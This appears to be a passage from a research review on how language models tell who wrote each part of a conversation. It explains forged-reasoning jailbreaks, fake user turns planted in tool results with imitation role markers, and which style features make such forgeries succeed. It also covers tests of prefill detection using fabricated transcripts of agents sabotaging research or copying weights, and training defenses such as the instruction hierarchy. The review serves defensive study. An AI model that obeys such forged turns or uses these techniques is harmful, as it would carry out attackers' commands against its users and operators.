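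The result held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues put 200 conversations inside tool markers and ran them through four open-weight models. The users' text still had an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, down from 84% to nearly 100% with the correct markers. Its average probability of being tool output never exceeded 20%.

The assistant's replies kept their apparent role even more strongly, at 85% to 98%. In the tomato conversation, they had a 92% probability of being assistant text even inside user markers. This may help explain why Wei and colleagues could pass off an invented exchange inside one user message as real history. The model's internal representation of an imitated reply can resemble that of its own words, even though the template assigns the reply to someone else.

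### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that should work only if a model mistakes someone else's text for its own reasoning. They had another model write a paragraph that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed, then put it in the user's message or on a web page. A model that followed the role markers would treat the paragraph as someone else's claim.

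The six OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested complied with 0% to 4% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests without the forged reasoning. Adding it produced success rates of 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models and over 80% on the other three. The attack also worked on models from three Chinese developers, with success rates of 74% to 92%. All of these models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect newer ones to learn to recognise the pattern.

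In the agent experiment, a false user command on a web page succeeded alone 26% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and at most 2% of the time on the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. A judge model counted any attempt by the agent to upload the private file as a success, even if the upload failed.

The quality of the argument made little difference. Some forgeries gave a plausible policy as the reason for complying, while others gave an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The plausible versions succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%. A model that evaluated the argument should have rejected many more of the absurd versions.

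Style mattered much more, as the rewritten forgeries described earlier showed. Ye and colleagues then removed one feature of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | Probability of being reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
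| All of the characteristic style removed | 20% | 10% |

The values in the two columns fall together, as expected if the attack works through role confusion. The paper attributes these figures to GPT-OSS-20B, but it also reports 61% and 10% as the averages for all six models, and elsewhere it gives GPT-OSS-20B a success rate above 80%. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

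These results could have a simpler explanation. Text that imitates a model's reasoning and ends by approving a request may usually precede a compliant answer, just as an agreeing prefill does. The model could continue that pattern without representing anyone as the speaker, and rewriting the text would also break the pattern.

### What the probes can and cannot prove

If role confusion causes these failures, the probe's reading should predict which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts, half with forged reasoning in its original style and half with the rewritten version, by how strongly the probe identified the forged text as reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the two halves differed greatly in both style and success rate, so part of this rise reflects the difference found in the earlier comparison.

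A second experiment kept the malicious command fixed and changed only the text around it, using 212 different frames. Some explicitly stated that the command came from a user or a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no source. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% when ranked by probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest probabilities to 70% in the group with the highest.

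To see whether the probe added anything to the stated source, Ye and colleagues fitted this equation:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × U + 0.84 (if the frame names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

U is the probability the probe assigns to the command being user text. Among frames that name the same source, a rise of 0.1 in U multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. The probe's estimate therefore helps predict success beyond what the frame's explicit claim predicts.

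The quantity the probe measures may not cause the model to obey. A well-formatted frame could raise U and also make the command easier to notice. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the activations while keeping the text the same, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

An experiment on a related question, reported in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), shows why such a test is necessary. The researchers gave models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, one from the system and one from the user. For example, the system might require JSON, a structured data format, while the user asked for plain prose. The researchers then trained probes on the activations just before the reply to predict which instruction the model would follow.

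The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 97% on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how each was worded and who gave each one, instead of the activations, reached 80%. The activations therefore added 17 points, much less than the probe's margin over guessing.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues next tried to change the outcome on four of the pairs by adding a vector to Llama's activations. Without an added vector, 13.2% of coherent replies followed the system instruction. Adding the average of four probes, one for each pair, raised this to 53.0%, but adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. Three standard methods of finding a direction produced directions that were far from parallel, although each separated the outcomes with at least 81% accuracy.

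A small invented example shows how a probe can mislead in the same way about roles. Let m be 1 for tool markers and −1 for user markers, and let s be 1 for tool-like style, −1 for user-like style and 0 for neutral text. Suppose the model has two activations:

a = m + 2s

b = m

On neutral text, a and b both equal m, so a probe could learn to rely on either. User-style text inside tool markers gives a = −1 and b = 1. A probe that relied on a would identify this text as the user's, and one that relied on b would identify it as a tool's. The result from the probe that relied on a would suggest that style had overridden the marker, even though b still recorded the marker exactly and the model could use it.

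Ye and colleagues showed that style and markers affect activations in overlapping ways. Their probes do not show that a model has lost all information about the true role, or which information drives its behavior. They also assume that a weighted sum of activations can represent a role. In support, they point out that markers, style and explicit claims all move the probe's reading in the expected direction, and that the reading predicts attack success. Edelman and colleagues later found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations detected spoofing more reliably, so the choice of training text affects what a probe measures.

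### False users and real users on closed models

Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models, but they can compare how the models respond to fake and real user messages, as in the Claude Opus 5 figures given earlier. Edelman and colleagues made this comparison for six models on AgentDojo's "workspace" tasks, using more than 100 random pairs of an ordinary task and a malicious one for each model. In the control runs, the user asked for the malicious task after the ordinary task was done. In the attack runs, the request appeared in a tool result, within a fabricated conversation that used imitation role markers.

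| Model | Real user | False user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

On four of the six models, the false user had nearly as much influence as the real one. Edelman and colleagues do not think Claude Opus 5 really gives false users more influence than real ones, since the margin of error includes 100%, which would mean equal influence.

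Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer malicious tasks for real users than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but slightly more for false ones. This suggests that a model can become more cautious about what it will do without getting better at recognising who is asking, though a difference this small from a sample of this size is weak evidence.

The attack also worked under some of the restrictions that real tools impose. AgentDojo normally formats tool results as YAML, which escapes certain characters. With YAML, the false user was still 86.6% as successful as the real one on GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, where line breaks and quotation marks were escaped, the false user was 82.6% as successful as the real one on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% as successful on Claude Opus 5.

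Models often refuse malicious tasks no matter who asks, so Edelman and colleagues also built a set of 24 tasks and drew both the user's task and the attacker's task from it. Many were everyday requests, such as adding a meeting mentioned in an email to a calendar. The attacker's task succeeded in 98.5% to 100% of runs on five models and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show the same partial resistance on AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%.

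### How a small network could get the role right

These failures are surprising because a transformer with only two layers can find the true role, as Edelman and colleagues proved by constructing one. Transformers use attention, in which each position gathers information from itself and earlier positions. In the first layer of their construction, each token gathers information from the token immediately before it, so the word "user" or "tool" carries a record of whether it directly follows a real opening marker. In the second layer, the position where the assistant is writing retrieves the role from the most recent of these words that directly follows a real marker.

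The same network can follow a faulty rule that also accepts imitation markers. A parameter in the construction, η, sets how much an imitation counts, from nothing at η = 0 to as much as a real marker at η = 1. In a conversation without imitations, every value of η produces exactly the same activations and answer. Training on such conversations therefore cannot favour the correct rule over the faulty one.

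A third rule ignores markers and judges by content. It gives each word x the score

ℓ(x) = log [P(x | user text) / P(x | tool text)]

and averages the scores of words near the end of the message. If "please" were four times as common in user text as in tool text, its score would be log 4, or about 1.4. A positive average indicates a user and a negative one a tool.

The table shows how each rule classifies a tool result that contains false user text. The results for the content rule are probabilities, and they assume that the two kinds of text differ enough to distinguish.

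| Rule | No attack | User-like content only | Imitation markers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust real and imitation markers | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

An attack that combines content and markers defeats both faulty rules, which could explain why Edelman and colleagues' full imitations worked on every model they tested. The proof shows what a network could compute but not which rule training will produce.

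### The "Who said what" test

Edelman and colleagues investigated which faulty rule a model relies on by asking it about conversations instead of giving it tasks. They chose a short snippet that appeared only once in a conversation and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They then checked the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as its next word against the true answer. Because the model only has to identify the sender, refusing to carry out a harmful task cannot hide a mistake about who sent it.

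In the misleading-content version, the researchers merged the contents of several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one message, without any imitation markers. They then asked about a part that originally came from a different role. A model that judged by content would name the original sender instead of the sender of the merged message.

In the fake-structure version, the researchers filled all the messages with random text from the internet, so that there were no clues about the sender in the content, and surrounded part of a message with imitation markers. They tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

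The models made different mistakes. Imitation markers fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers alone. Few of the models seemed to use the correct rule.

Edelman and colleagues found that the results depended on the exact wording of the question, so the test does not give a stable measure of each model's habits. They do not claim that a model uses the same mix of cues in every situation. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because they selected the best imitation marker for each model but did not search for the most misleading content in the same way.

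### A toy model of how the habit forms

Developers of closed models do not publish enough about their training to show where these habits come from, so Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language. They sampled the tokens in user messages and tool messages from two different distributions, which gave each type of message a recognisable style. They sampled the assistant's reply from a third distribution if it followed a user message and from a fourth if it followed a tool message. To predict the reply well, the network had to identify whether a user or a tool had just spoken.

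The training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the documents had no boundaries between messages. The other 10% had role labels and markers made of ordinary tokens, like the scripts and transcripts that real models read.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had real reserved markers. Content and markers always agreed, and the network learned only from the assistant's tokens.
3. In adversarial training, half of the documents had a user or tool message filled with tokens from the other role's distribution. The correct reply still depended on the true role.

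After the second stage, the network was nearly perfect on normal conversations. Imitation markers alone did not fool it, but misleading content did, with or without imitation markers. The network attended mostly to nearby content and largely ignored the markers, which explains both results. Its resistance to imitation markers therefore did not mean that it could tell real markers from false ones.

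The third stage largely corrected the errors caused by misleading content. But imitation markers, which had previously failed on their own, now worked, and an attack that combined them with misleading content remained almost as effective as before. The network now relied on the role labels instead of the content, whether the markers before those labels were real or imitation.

Imitation markers had appeared only in pretraining, where they marked real changes of speaker. Later training did not penalise the network for relying on them, because the correct rule and the faulty one gave the same answers on all the later data, as with η in the two-layer construction.

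The average pattern across 64 training runs was the same, and three-layer networks behaved similarly. But the toy language is much simpler than a real one, because its messages are meaningless strings of random tokens with role-specific frequencies. The results show that training against one kind of attack can create a weakness to another, but not that this happened in any particular commercial model.

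### The same test on Qwen3.5-27B

Edelman and colleagues checked part of this result on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, which failed every attack in the "Who said what" test. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks held out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version | No attack | Misleading content | Imitations of Qwen's markers | Other imitation markers |
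|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against misleading content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Trained against imitation markers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new examples of the kind of attack it had trained on, but this training barely helped it resist the other kind. The second copy identified every imitation of Qwen's own markers despite never having trained on them, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden strings. But it had not learned to rely on the real markers in general, since misleading content still fooled it every time.

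The original model already failed on imitation markers, so this experiment could not repeat the toy network's change from resisting them to accepting them as real. It supports only the narrower claim that training against one cue does little to change the model's reliance on the other. Edelman and colleagues did not report training a copy on both kinds of attack.

### Does style dominate, or does it depend on the model?

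Ye and colleagues conclude that style dominates role markers. Edelman and colleagues find that models use different mixtures of content and structure. The experiments compared different cues, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

In the tomato conversation and the tests with tool markers, Ye and colleagues tested style against real markers but included no imitation markers, so those tests could show that style outweighed a real marker but not how it would compare with a false one. Their experiment with 212 frames did vary imitation markers, and several of the frames with the highest probability of being user text imitated chat formats. Ye and colleagues also note that position and explicit claims affect the apparent role. Edelman and colleagues therefore simplify when they attribute to Ye and colleagues the hypothesis that models identify the speaker by style alone.

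The two groups also studied different models. Ye and colleagues used probes on four open-weight models, and style strongly affected the readings. In the question test, Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost immune to misleading content, so style does not dominate in every model. Based on the toy network, one possible reason is that training against ordinary prompt injections reduced the model's reliance on content. Google has not published enough about the model's training to confirm this.

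Both sets of results are consistent with real markers strongly influencing models, because other cues can outweigh a marker when they conflict with it. In the fixed-text experiments by Zhan and colleagues, encoding the same characters as reserved tokens greatly increased an attack's success on Llama 3.1.

### Conflicts between genuine roles

Even if models recognised roles well, they would still need to give each role the right authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment and a study by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this with instructions in their genuine roles and no attempt at deception. *Position, Role or Label?*, the 2026 study, separated three things that usually change together: where an instruction appears, which role carries it, and what its text claims about its source.

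In one of the study's 1,080 scenarios, the model must name the fields in a piece of data. The operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different style of capitalisation. Because a reply can follow only one of them, a program can determine which source the model followed. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS families and collected almost 1.9 million replies. They ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning, giving 26 configurations in total. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

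When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Both instructions had the user role throughout, so the role could not explain the change.

The system role protected the operator's policy in some model families but not in others. When the policy came first and a later message contradicted it, Qwen 3 followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 did so 12% to 42% of the time, and the two GPT-OSS models did so 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which may explain the difference, but the families also differ in chat format and other training.

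Laddha and colleagues then moved the policy from the real system or developer message to a user message, but kept the label calling it the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, this made models 6 to 49 points more likely to follow the policy in all 26 configurations. A plain-text label was thus more effective than the real role, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that stating a source in words changes the apparent role.

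However, that comparison does not isolate the effect of the role. The templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. The drop did not appear in any configuration in formatting tasks, which had no task tools. On GPT-OSS, the real role helped the policy by 11 to 14 points in those tasks.

The effect of message boundaries also complicates Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results. They measured the authority of the system role as:

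authority = (share of wins for the system instruction) − (share of wins for the first instruction when both are in one user message)

The result was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for GPT-OSS-20B, but −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers describe Llama as "anti-hierarchy" because the system role seems to count against an instruction. But the first term comes from two separate messages and the second from one. Laddha and colleagues found that separating two instructions, with no change of role, lowered the first one's score by 20 to 61 points. Llama's deficit of 29 points is within that range, so it could come from the message boundary alone. Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama, but a control with both instructions in separate user messages would show whether the boundary explains the deficit.

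The accurate probe on Llama predicts which instruction the model will follow. A model could represent that outcome without representing which instruction should take priority, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model recognises the system's authority and disregards it. The evidence that role confusion contributes to such failures comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared the system and user readings of GPT-OSS-20B on 160 conflicts between genuine system and user instructions. The ratio of the two readings ranked a case where the model followed the user's instruction above one where it did not 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length and 50% for chance. Role confusion therefore partly predicts which instruction the model follows even without an attacker, but it leaves much unexplained.

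In the same model, Ye and colleagues found that the probability a probe gave to text being from the system role depended mostly on position. It approached 100% for unmarked text near the start of the input, but was only 5% for a real system message inserted 100 tokens later. Laddha and colleagues found that a developer message placed last won about 88% of its conflicts on both GPT-OSS models, compared with 54% to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message. The late developer marker therefore clearly affected which instruction the model followed, though a late message with high authority should have had little advantage over ordinary text if the system-role probability alone decided what the model obeyed. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the developer role is not the system role, but a probe for the system role would not necessarily have predicted the developer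 marker's effect.

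## Tests of whether models recognise and stand by their own past words

To learn whether a model takes a forged reply for its own, researchers have to ask it who wrote the text and watch what it does next. Wang and colleagues did both, and they call a model's ability to tell its own text from inserted or edited text "prefill awareness". They measured it because safety evaluators often write part of a model's output themselves to see how it behaves in a rare situation, and a model that noticed the inserted text might behave better.

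### Harmless choices and forged preferences

If a model rejects a forged turn announcing a plan to seize power, it may be reacting from safety training without recognising that someone inserted the text. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. They asked each model 1,527 of these questions in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. They then inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejects.

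They inserted it in one of three places. A past-turn insertion is a complete forged reply from the assistant. In the earlier video-game example, Opus 4.5 normally prefers independent ("indie") games to blockbusters, but the forged reply picked blockbusters and praised their "wow factor". The user then said "Got it" and asked for one final answer. Opus 4.5 replied "Honestly? Indie games" and gave its reasons, without mentioning that it had apparently just said the opposite.

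A direct-answer insertion is a response prefill that stops mid-sentence. A thinking insertion supplies the start of the reasoning that comes before the reply. The researchers could not write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so they put an imitation of it in the visible reply.

For the main test, the model being tested wrote the inserted text itself, in a separate request that told it which option to favour. The forgeries were therefore close to its own style, which made the test harder than one using another model's text.

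Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own or whether someone had inserted some of it, and they made it answer immediately, without reasoning. To measure resistance, they used another model to judge whether the final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. A model can resist without detecting the insertion, since it might simply change its position.

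### What Claude Opus 4.5 noticed

The table gives Opus 4.5's results when the inserted text opposed its preference.

| Insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an untampered conversation, so its detections were not guesses. But it missed 91% of the forged earlier turns, the kind an attacker with access to the message list would use.

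Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models detected almost nothing but sometimes resisted.

The detection rates depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the model had written every word, without mentioning an attack, Opus 4.5 did worse in every condition. It did better when they let it reason first or explained how such insertions work and what to look for. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning.

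Forged earlier turns remained harder to detect. Wang and colleagues report this comparison as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of insertions detected and the share of genuine conversations accepted, so guessing scores 50%. With the better prompts, Opus 4.5 reached 69% to 72% on forged earlier turns. If it still made no false accusations, it would have detected about 40% of the forged turns.

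When Opus 4.5 explained its suspicions, it often cited something other than who wrote the words. For altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible thinking block. For forged earlier turns, half cited a contradiction between the earlier answer and the final one. In the tests with opposing text, Opus 4.5 created that contradiction by returning to its usual choice. Some of the detections may therefore have resulted from its resistance to the text rather than caused it.

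### Style affects detection and preference affects resistance

Wang and colleagues varied the content and style of the insertions separately to find out what the two responses depend on. They compared text that argued against the model's preference with text that argued for it. They also had other models reword each insertion without changing its position or arguments.

On Opus 4.5, rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 34%. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied those odds by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, which would raise a 2% chance to about 40%. Rewording had little or no effect on resistance.

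Preference was the main influence on resistance in all eight models, while style was the main influence on detection only in the three Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that detected insertions above chance, responded to the opposing preference and not to the style.

Two further experiments support the idea that models use style to recognise their own words. In the first, the researchers showed Opus 4.5 five of its genuine answers to imitate before it wrote the insertions. Its later detection rate fell to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds. In the second, they had a model rewrite the insertions in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of these, while DeepSeek V3 accepted every one as its own. A lack of evidence does not easily explain DeepSeek's failure. It may not have understood the question as one about style, or may have treated pirate speech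 as a role it had agreed to play.

Forged answers also swayed Opus 4.5 more easily on questions where its stated preferences had been less consistent, but its detection rate hardly changed.

### Transcripts of misconduct and the missing control

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 longer, artificial transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's parameters without permission. They cut each transcript off partway through the misconduct, let the model continue it, and asked whether it had written the earlier messages.

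Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the fabricated examples of misconduct, far above its detection rate for harmless preferences. But the experiment had no control, because models rarely produce such misconduct on their own and the researchers had no genuine examples to mix in. The 88% could therefore reflect a tendency to deny any misconduct, including the model's own, rather than an ability to recognise fabrication.

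Their tests on ordinary transcripts make this a serious possibility. The transcripts included coding tasks that one of six models had actually carried out. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember "the whole thinking process" behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied producing most of its own successful work.

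A model's accuracy also changed with the type of conversation. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding transcripts and 52% on everyday chats, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. We would not expect this reversal if each model had a general ability to recognise its own words.

The researchers found that their own software had caused some misleading results. When the testing program reloaded a saved conversation, it added hidden tags to the messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags cut its attribution rate on everyday chats from 34% to 10%. The rate on coding tasks rose from 43% to 51%, but each condition had only 47 transcripts. Without inspecting the raw requests, an evaluator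 could have mistaken the effect of the tags for self-recognition.

### Models asked only to continue

In a real attack, nobody asks the model whether its history is genuine, so Wang and colleagues tested whether models would mention tampering without being asked. They took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models to continue helping with the task. They collected 2,772 continuations from each model, including some from unaltered conversations. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

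Several of these models could identify the replaced turns when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 would rate a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original turn about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than chance.

In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the assistant's turns were short and casual until the researchers inserted a long, formal list of resources written by GPT-4o mini. When asked whether text had been inserted, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability at 85% and pointed to the change of style. When asked only to continue the conversation, it raised no objection and wrote another formal list.

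The original turns in this experiment came from public conversation datasets, so the tested models had not written those either. A model that recognised only its own words should have denied writing any of the history. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can detect that one turn does not fit the others, which is a narrower ability than recognising its own words.

### Altered reasoning in open-weight models

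In an earlier, informal study from 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. Here too, the models rarely flagged the edits without being asked, though they noticed more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, extended this work to four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the reasoning traces and asked the models to identify the altered ones. The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have altered the reasoning. With a warning, they did slightly better, but often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers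 had deleted the second half of the reasoning.

When told that their reasoning contained an inserted step unrelated to the problem, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

Napa and colleagues also tested the models on reasoning that another model had written. The models detected changes in it about as well as in their own reasoning, so they were probably responding to oddities in the argument rather than departures from their own usual patterns. This differs from the Claude results, in which style mattered a lot, but agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that open-weight models detected almost nothing. Napa and colleagues could not test the strongest closed models because the companies behind them do not let outsiders supply hidden reasoning.

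### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model that leaves an error in its conversation history unchallenged may also invent support for it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three new sets of questions. The models often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When the researchers presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%.

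Zhang and colleagues use the term snowballing for when a model makes a second mistake that fits its first, even though it had the knowledge to avoid the second. For example, a model might say that 91 is prime and explain that no smaller number except 1 divides it, but answer yes when asked in a new conversation whether 7 divides 91.

Both of those models are now obsolete, but a similar pattern appears in newer ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and compares the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one:

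relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this one supported)

A value of 1 would mean that the previous claim made no difference. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models grew. Part of this comes from subjects that a model knows nothing about, where every claim is likely to be wrong. In responses that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

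The comparison does not prove that one error causes the next, because a response can move from an easy part of a subject to a hard part, where errors are more likely anyway. A larger model can also have a higher ratio because it makes fewer errors after correct claims, even if it makes no more after wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic experiments are better evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers put the errors into the history themselves.

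### Changing an answer the model can see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested more directly whether a model favours its own earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, and let it change its mind. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

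In half of the conditions, the conversation included the model's first answer. In the others, the researchers replaced the first answer with "xx" but kept a record of it, so they could still tell whether the model had changed its answer. In a further experiment, they told the model that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size.

| Condition | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
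|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% changed | 13.1% changed |
| Adviser disagreed | 85.0% changed | 39.2% changed |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% changed | 33.2% changed |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to someone else. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was visible.

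The theories of why models trust their apparent history make different predictions about what happens when an earlier answer is credited to another model. If the answer matters only as an example to continue, its supposed author should make little difference. Here the effect depended entirely on the supposed author, which favours an account based on consistency or on the character of the speaker. Kumaran and colleagues also explain the result as a drive for self-consistency. The model's behaviour was not simply rational, because only its own answer made it less willing to change its mind, even though that answer gave it little information it could not work out again, while an answer from a second, equally capable model is some evidence about the latitude.

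One of the study's control experiments amounted to a forged turn. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer. The forged answer therefore had limited influence when the model could easily check the facts. The researchers did not test a forged answer to a question the model found difficult, where we would expect more influence.

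If models stick to earlier statements as people do, a reason to change should work better than a simple invitation to reconsider. The results are consistent with this. When Gemma's first answer was visible and the adviser's answer was hidden, Gemma never changed its answer, although the prompt allowed it to. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more often the more accurate the adviser was said to be.

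But it gave disagreement too much weight. Suppose the model is 80% sure of B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to disagreement. A shift of that size would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential. The same model can therefore defend an answer for no good reason and then abandon it too easily when someone objects.

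Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the strength of this bias depended on the wording of the prompt and how much of the context remained, and that larger models may show less of it. The bias also affects how models assess their own conduct. Khullar et al. (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, mainly when they actually produced it.

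### Noticing a forgery and acting on it

A model can be wrong about who wrote a record or, separately, about how much weight to give it. Opus 4.5 followed about four in five of the altered openings that it later identified, so a model that accepts forged text has not necessarily failed to notice it. It may have recognised the forgery only when asked, or it may have had no reason to abandon a harmless sentence already begun.

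A model can also reject a forgery without noticing it. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with 331 questions about ethics and about goals such as gaining power. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. One conversation included a forged earlier turn in which Opus 4.5 appeared to say that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. The model reversed the verdict and apologised for "overthinking it to an absurd degree", as if it had written the forged turn itself.

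This kind of resistance hinders an attacker as much as detection does, at least when the forged text contradicts a firm preference. It protects the model less when the model has no settled view or could reasonably have given the forged reply.

These experiments also suggest that Opus 4.5 has the idea that a turn could be forged but seldom uses it. When Wang and colleagues warned it in the system message that some of its text might not be its own, its detection of opposing insertions rose by 24 to 28 points and its resistance to them by 17 to 45. But the warning also made Opus 4.5 abandon its own genuine answers more often, in 12% of untampered conversations with an earlier turn, up from 1%.

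## Training and architecture experiments that try to make roles hold

Several groups have changed the model itself to try to make it handle roles correctly without a warning in its system message. Some changed the training examples. Others changed the numbers that represent each token, or gave each role its own stream of input. Another group did not change the model but monitored its activations for mistakes about who was speaking.

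### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that determines which one a model should follow when they conflict. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. They trained models on conversations in which lower-ranking text contradicts higher-ranking text and the target reply follows the higher-ranking source.

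Wu, Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the training data for *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) because OpenAI could not share the original. In 2,000 conversations, they inserted stray instructions into the data and left the correct answers unchanged. In another 2,000, they added user messages that tried to change the system's instructions, and GPT-4o wrote replies that followed the original ones.

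StruQ, a 2024 method from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, addresses the narrower problem of instructions hidden in data. It separates the instruction from the data with new reserved tokens and trains the model to ignore any instruction on the data side. In one training example, the task is to shorten a paragraph about a rock band that ends with a request to summarise a film. The correct output is only the shortened paragraph. Other examples put a fabricated reply before the stray request to make the first task seem finished. SecAlign, a 2025 method from an overlapping group, has the same goal but uses preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another.

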